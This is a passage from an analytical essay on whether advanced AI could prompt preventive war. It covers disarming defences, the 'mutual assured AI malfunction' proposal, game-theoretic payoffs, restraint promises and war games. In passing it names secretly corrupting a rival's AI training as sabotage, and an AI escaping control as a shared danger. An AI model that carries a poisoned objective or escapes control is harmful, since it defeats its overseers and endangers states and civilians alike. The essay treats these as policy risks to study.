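| Neither side | 6 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| Only the builder | 3.3 years | 8 years | 4.7 years |
| Both sides | 3.3 years | 4.4 years | 1.1 years |

The rival is in most danger if only the builder has the AI. If both have it, the rival spends less time without a deterrent than in the original timeline, but it has to decide sooner what to do. Governments may not get faster at noticing a threat and agreeing on a response. If that takes 18 months, a six-year programme leaves four and a half years for talks, while the faster 3.3-year programme leaves less than two. The faster programme also allows a smaller total shift without war. The limit in the earlier bargaining example was just under 8 points a year, so the rival's odds could fall by about 46 points over six years but only about 26 over 3.3 years.

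In this example, the rival could still watch production by satellite for three years, because AI would not hide factories and rocket launches. Better software for a defence already in place would give much less warning. If an update let existing sensors distinguish warheads from decoys, a weak defence could become a strong one without any change visible from space.

James Fearon, known for his work on the commitment problem, doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence would be enormously complex and impossible to test under real conditions. The other side could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its computers off from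 outside networks or deliver its warheads by another route. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction.

If Fearon is right, the first premise of the argument for striking early is false. He is persuasive about a perfect defence, but if the side building the defence struck first, it would only need to stop a weakened retaliation. It could not test that ability under realistic conditions either, so it would be risking its cities by relying on simulations.

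Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true. A rival could therefore attack to stop a capability that was never feasible. *Triple Risk* gives reasons to expect such mistakes. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capabilities, which researchers still measure badly. One state may also have broken into the other's military networks without the other knowing, so that both enter a war expecting to win.

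The same paper warns that a weaker state that is losing ground might automate its nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation could make retaliation after a disarming strike more certain and so reduce the pressure to attack first, but a technical fault in the automated system could also start a war.

Two other contributors to the collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, disagree about whether speed is dangerous in itself. Kreps fears a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI, and thinks a fast, transparent race might be safer. Brundage fears that haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. The table supports Kreps only when both sides have the AI. Even then, they would have to show each other their progress, and a state hoping for a surprise advantage would not want to.

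### Keeping a monopoly or preventing one

Burdette and Demelash identified variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. They assumed that rapid technical progress would continue and studied its political effects. They found war unlikely, but more likely to be started to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

A state that wants to prevent a monopoly on AGI has to attack before its opponent has it. It risks war over a technology that may never arrive, against an opponent that may be at least as strong. A state that already has AGI knows much better what it would lose by sharing it, and AGI may have improved its chances of winning a war. The side building a disarming defence is in a similar position while it has a temporary lead.

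Even so, the more likely kind of war could be rare. For example, the chance that a state attacks might be 1 percent when it fears an opponent's monopoly and 3 percent when it wants to keep its own.

The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion, but its framework covers "preventive military action", whereas the first version referred to preventive war. The change is useful because a state could sabotage a laboratory or bomb a single site without starting a war, so an attack could be likely even if war is not.

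The newsletter Import AI draws a dilemma from the paper. If the risk of attack depends on how powerful leaders believe AI will be, experts who explain its potential to them may make an attack more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, since they would eventually learn about AI from someone else, perhaps in a crisis. Experts would do better to explain the obstacles to a disarming strike as well.

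### The threat to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival become the only one with superintelligence. A rival that controlled it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They therefore expect other states to disable the project before it succeeds.

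They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A state might begin by secretly corrupting the training of an AI system and go on to cyberattacks or bombing. Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the targets could include the project's energy supply as well as its data centres.

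A rival following this logic would strike the research that might lead to a disarming defence, years before there was a radar or interceptor to bomb. The case for striking that early depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that the project produces superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would then make a disarming defence possible, and a 40 percent chance that the builder would use such a defence to dominate the rival. The chance of all three happening is 6 percent.

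If the rival counts being dominated as a loss of 100, its expected loss from doing nothing is 6. A cyberattack that halved the danger would reduce that loss by 3, so it would be worthwhile if it added an expected loss of less than 3. A bombing raid that removed the danger completely would eliminate the full loss of 6. But if the raid carried a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that was also a loss of 100, it would add an expected loss of 10. The same fears can therefore justify sabotage but fall well short of justifying a raid.

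In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the MAIM proposal. They do not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, and think intelligence on the other side's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

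They also argue that the threat of attack could encourage a state to hurry, because reaching superintelligence first might let it prevent the attack. In Bas and Coe's models, states put off a preventive strike until a programme looks close to success, but with AI this could easily be too late. Both sides would therefore have reason to strike early on weak evidence, and Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

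Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it depends on each side's readiness to attack first, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate. These objections are stronger against bombing than against quiet sabotage, which does not require hitting every target and which a government can stop if it learns it was mistaken.

Mazarr also questions whether there will be a moment of sudden danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new goods. In his judgement, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. *Triple Risk* similarly finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mazarr acknowledges that leaders might change their minds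 if a single clear threshold appeared.

### When sabotage becomes the best policy

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not its rival cooperates. The prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Shared dangers, such as an AI that escapes control, can make cooperation possible.

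Invented payoffs show how a shared danger changes the game. In the second row, a dangerous race costs each country 2 unless both cooperate.

| | Both cooperate | Only one sabotages | Both sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared danger | 3 each | 4 for the saboteur, 1 for the victim | 2 each |
| Shared danger | 3 each | 2 for the saboteur, −1 for the victim | 0 each |

Without a shared danger, sabotage is always the better choice for each country, although when both sabotage, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both cooperated. With a shared danger, each should do what it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the second situation a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap* and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one.

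They reach this conclusion from an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. That advantage would have to include defeating nuclear deterrence, so a rival that shared the assumption would have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. It would hold back only if it did not understand the danger, did not know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the rival as letting the project succeed, so they expect the rival to launch a limited attack that it hopes to contain.

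Their solution is an agreement with inspections, which they think would work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree, arguing in their chapter of the 2025 collection edited at RAND and Pennsylvania that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel whose rules make military systems recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware.

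Vaynman and Volpe seem closer to the truth, at least for the United States. Companies with large civilian businesses build its leading AI systems, and the Pentagon has made agreements with four of them, as Patell and Guest note. A treaty limiting missile defence hardware would avoid much of this difficulty but would do little about software updates.

### Data centres as targets

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The report considers what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. It does not predict that AGI will arrive, but examines four possible phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it.

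*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also thought a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He was asking the government to prepare for such decisions, not to attack now. A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

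Stokes's report itself cautions that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn it into wealth or weapons at a reasonable cost, and this might not work. The four phases could also be hard to tell apart if nobody could observe when AGI arrived. An American president might then have to choose between attacking before there was a real threat and attacking after it was too late.

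In this scenario, the United States would be falling behind, but it would still have a much larger nuclear arsenal than China. The potential attacker would be stronger than its target, as in 1950 and 1969.

Armed forces have already attacked data centres in the 2026 Iran war. According to Georgia Tech, a missile apparently fired by the United States or Israel hit an Iranian bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on 2 April. These attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they took place during a war and in countries without nuclear weapons, so they are a poor guide to a peacetime attack on China or the United States.

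Bombing might also fail to stop the programme. A trained AI system is a set of files that engineers can copy, so destroying the computers that trained it would not destroy a copy stored elsewhere. The attack would slow further training, but the builder could still use the surviving copy to help design weapons if enough computers remained to run it. Iran's stock of enriched uranium posed a similar problem.

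### Promising not to use the advantage

A builder could also try to reassure its rival by promising not to use its new power to destroy or dominate it. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and look for ways the United States could make such a promise believable.

They identify two obstacles, which they call the power shift and type shift problems. The first is that a country's present behaviour and incentives may mean little once it is much stronger. A fine or deposit that looks enormous today could look trivial once AI has made the economy many times larger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to do so.

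The type shift problem also weakened Reagan's offer to share SDI, because later leaders may have different goals from current ones, and power can change the people who hold it.

A simple calculation shows the effect of each problem. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the builder is aggressive. Every restrained government would promise not to exploit its advantage, but so would 90 percent of aggressive ones, since they could break the promise later. Hearing the promise should therefore lower the rival's estimate only to 28 percent. If the builder instead took a more burdensome measure, one that every restrained government but only 10 percent of aggressive ones would accept, the estimate should fall to about 4 percent. If each of the next two elections then had a 10 percent chance of replacing a restrained government with an aggressive one, the rival should put the chance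 of facing an aggressive builder after the second at 22 percent.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination very difficult or impossible whoever was in power. Their other ideas include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI systems behave, and changing how the government approves the use of powerful AI. A later government could rewrite such rules, so for a missile defence, the delayed deployment described earlier would be more convincing, because the rival could still retaliate if the builder broke its promise.

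The promise can prevent war without being completely believable. In the earlier example, where an attack had an even chance of success and failure led to disaster, attacking made sense only if the rival was at least 56 percent sure that the builder would otherwise disarm and trample it. If the rival began at 60 percent, even modest reassurance could keep the peace.

Patell and Guest answer the objection that restraint gives too much away to an adversary. They argue that the United States would practise restraint for its own benefit, to avoid a terrible war, and that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory. They also warn that private companies can alarm foreign governments. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power.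 A rival could therefore keep watching the companies even after a government promised restraint.

### Riding out the shift

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand an opponent's advances in AI. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and keeping the ability to respond. The United States would make its AI infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster whichever country leads, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

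Mazarr's plan for resilience includes hiding and dispersing data centres, hardening them against attack and keeping spare capacity. If an attack on AI infrastructure would achieve little, a government has less reason to threaten or fear one. Mazarr also wants formal promises not to attack the other side's AI projects, better intelligence and enough investment to keep up.

Hardening data centres works better when both countries do it. A builder that hardened its data centres would remove the rival's easiest way to slow a disarming defence, and the rival might then have to choose between accepting the defence and bombing its radars. Mobile missiles and submarines would add more to the rival's own resilience than a better-protected AI laboratory would.

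### What players do in games

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI, teams represent governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that there are typically four teams. The developers report that companies usually end up racing and emphasise safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. They also report that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI.

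This shows that players can reach the argument for a preventive attack without much historical prompting, and that they do not find it absurd. But the game is about an AI race with very high stakes, so players are largely given the argument's first premise, that a great shift in power is coming. Real leaders would first have to decide whether that premise was true, and players, unlike them, lose nothing if they attack and are wrong.

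*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of RAND "Day After AGI" exercises that used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants concluded that success would depend heavily on preparations made before the crisis. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. This supports the case for riding out a shock, but the scenario did not involve deciding whether to attack a country that was about to gain a disarming capability.

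The Republic of Agora (2024) republished a report on war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Chinese teams faced defeat on the island in twelve games and recommended using nuclear weapons in seven. Two American teams then withdrew, one attacked China's nuclear forces, and another struck Chinese military targets with nuclear weapons. Three attacked what China valued most, such as its cities, and those games ended in global catastrophe.

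The variety of these responses is more informative than the count, because it suggests that a state planning a limited strike cannot safely assume the other side will respond as expected. The report warns that nobody can infer the probability of nuclear use from the results. Even if the players had been real leaders making independent decisions, seven uses in twelve crises would be consistent with a true rate from about 28 to 85 percent.

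More carefully designed games could answer narrower questions. Writers at War on the Rocks, a defence website, describe analytic war games run like experiments, with controlled conditions and many repetitions. Researchers could tell half the teams that a missile defence will be working in two years and the other half that it will take six, keeping everything else the same. Comparing how often each group attacked would show how the deadline affected those players.

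Such an experiment would need about 200 games in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference if 10 percent of teams attacked under the long deadline and 20 percent under the short one. AI players could make that many games affordable, but the War on the Rocks article warns that researchers would first have to calibrate them. The obvious benchmark is human play, but human players have made this decision only in games, with no real cities at stake.
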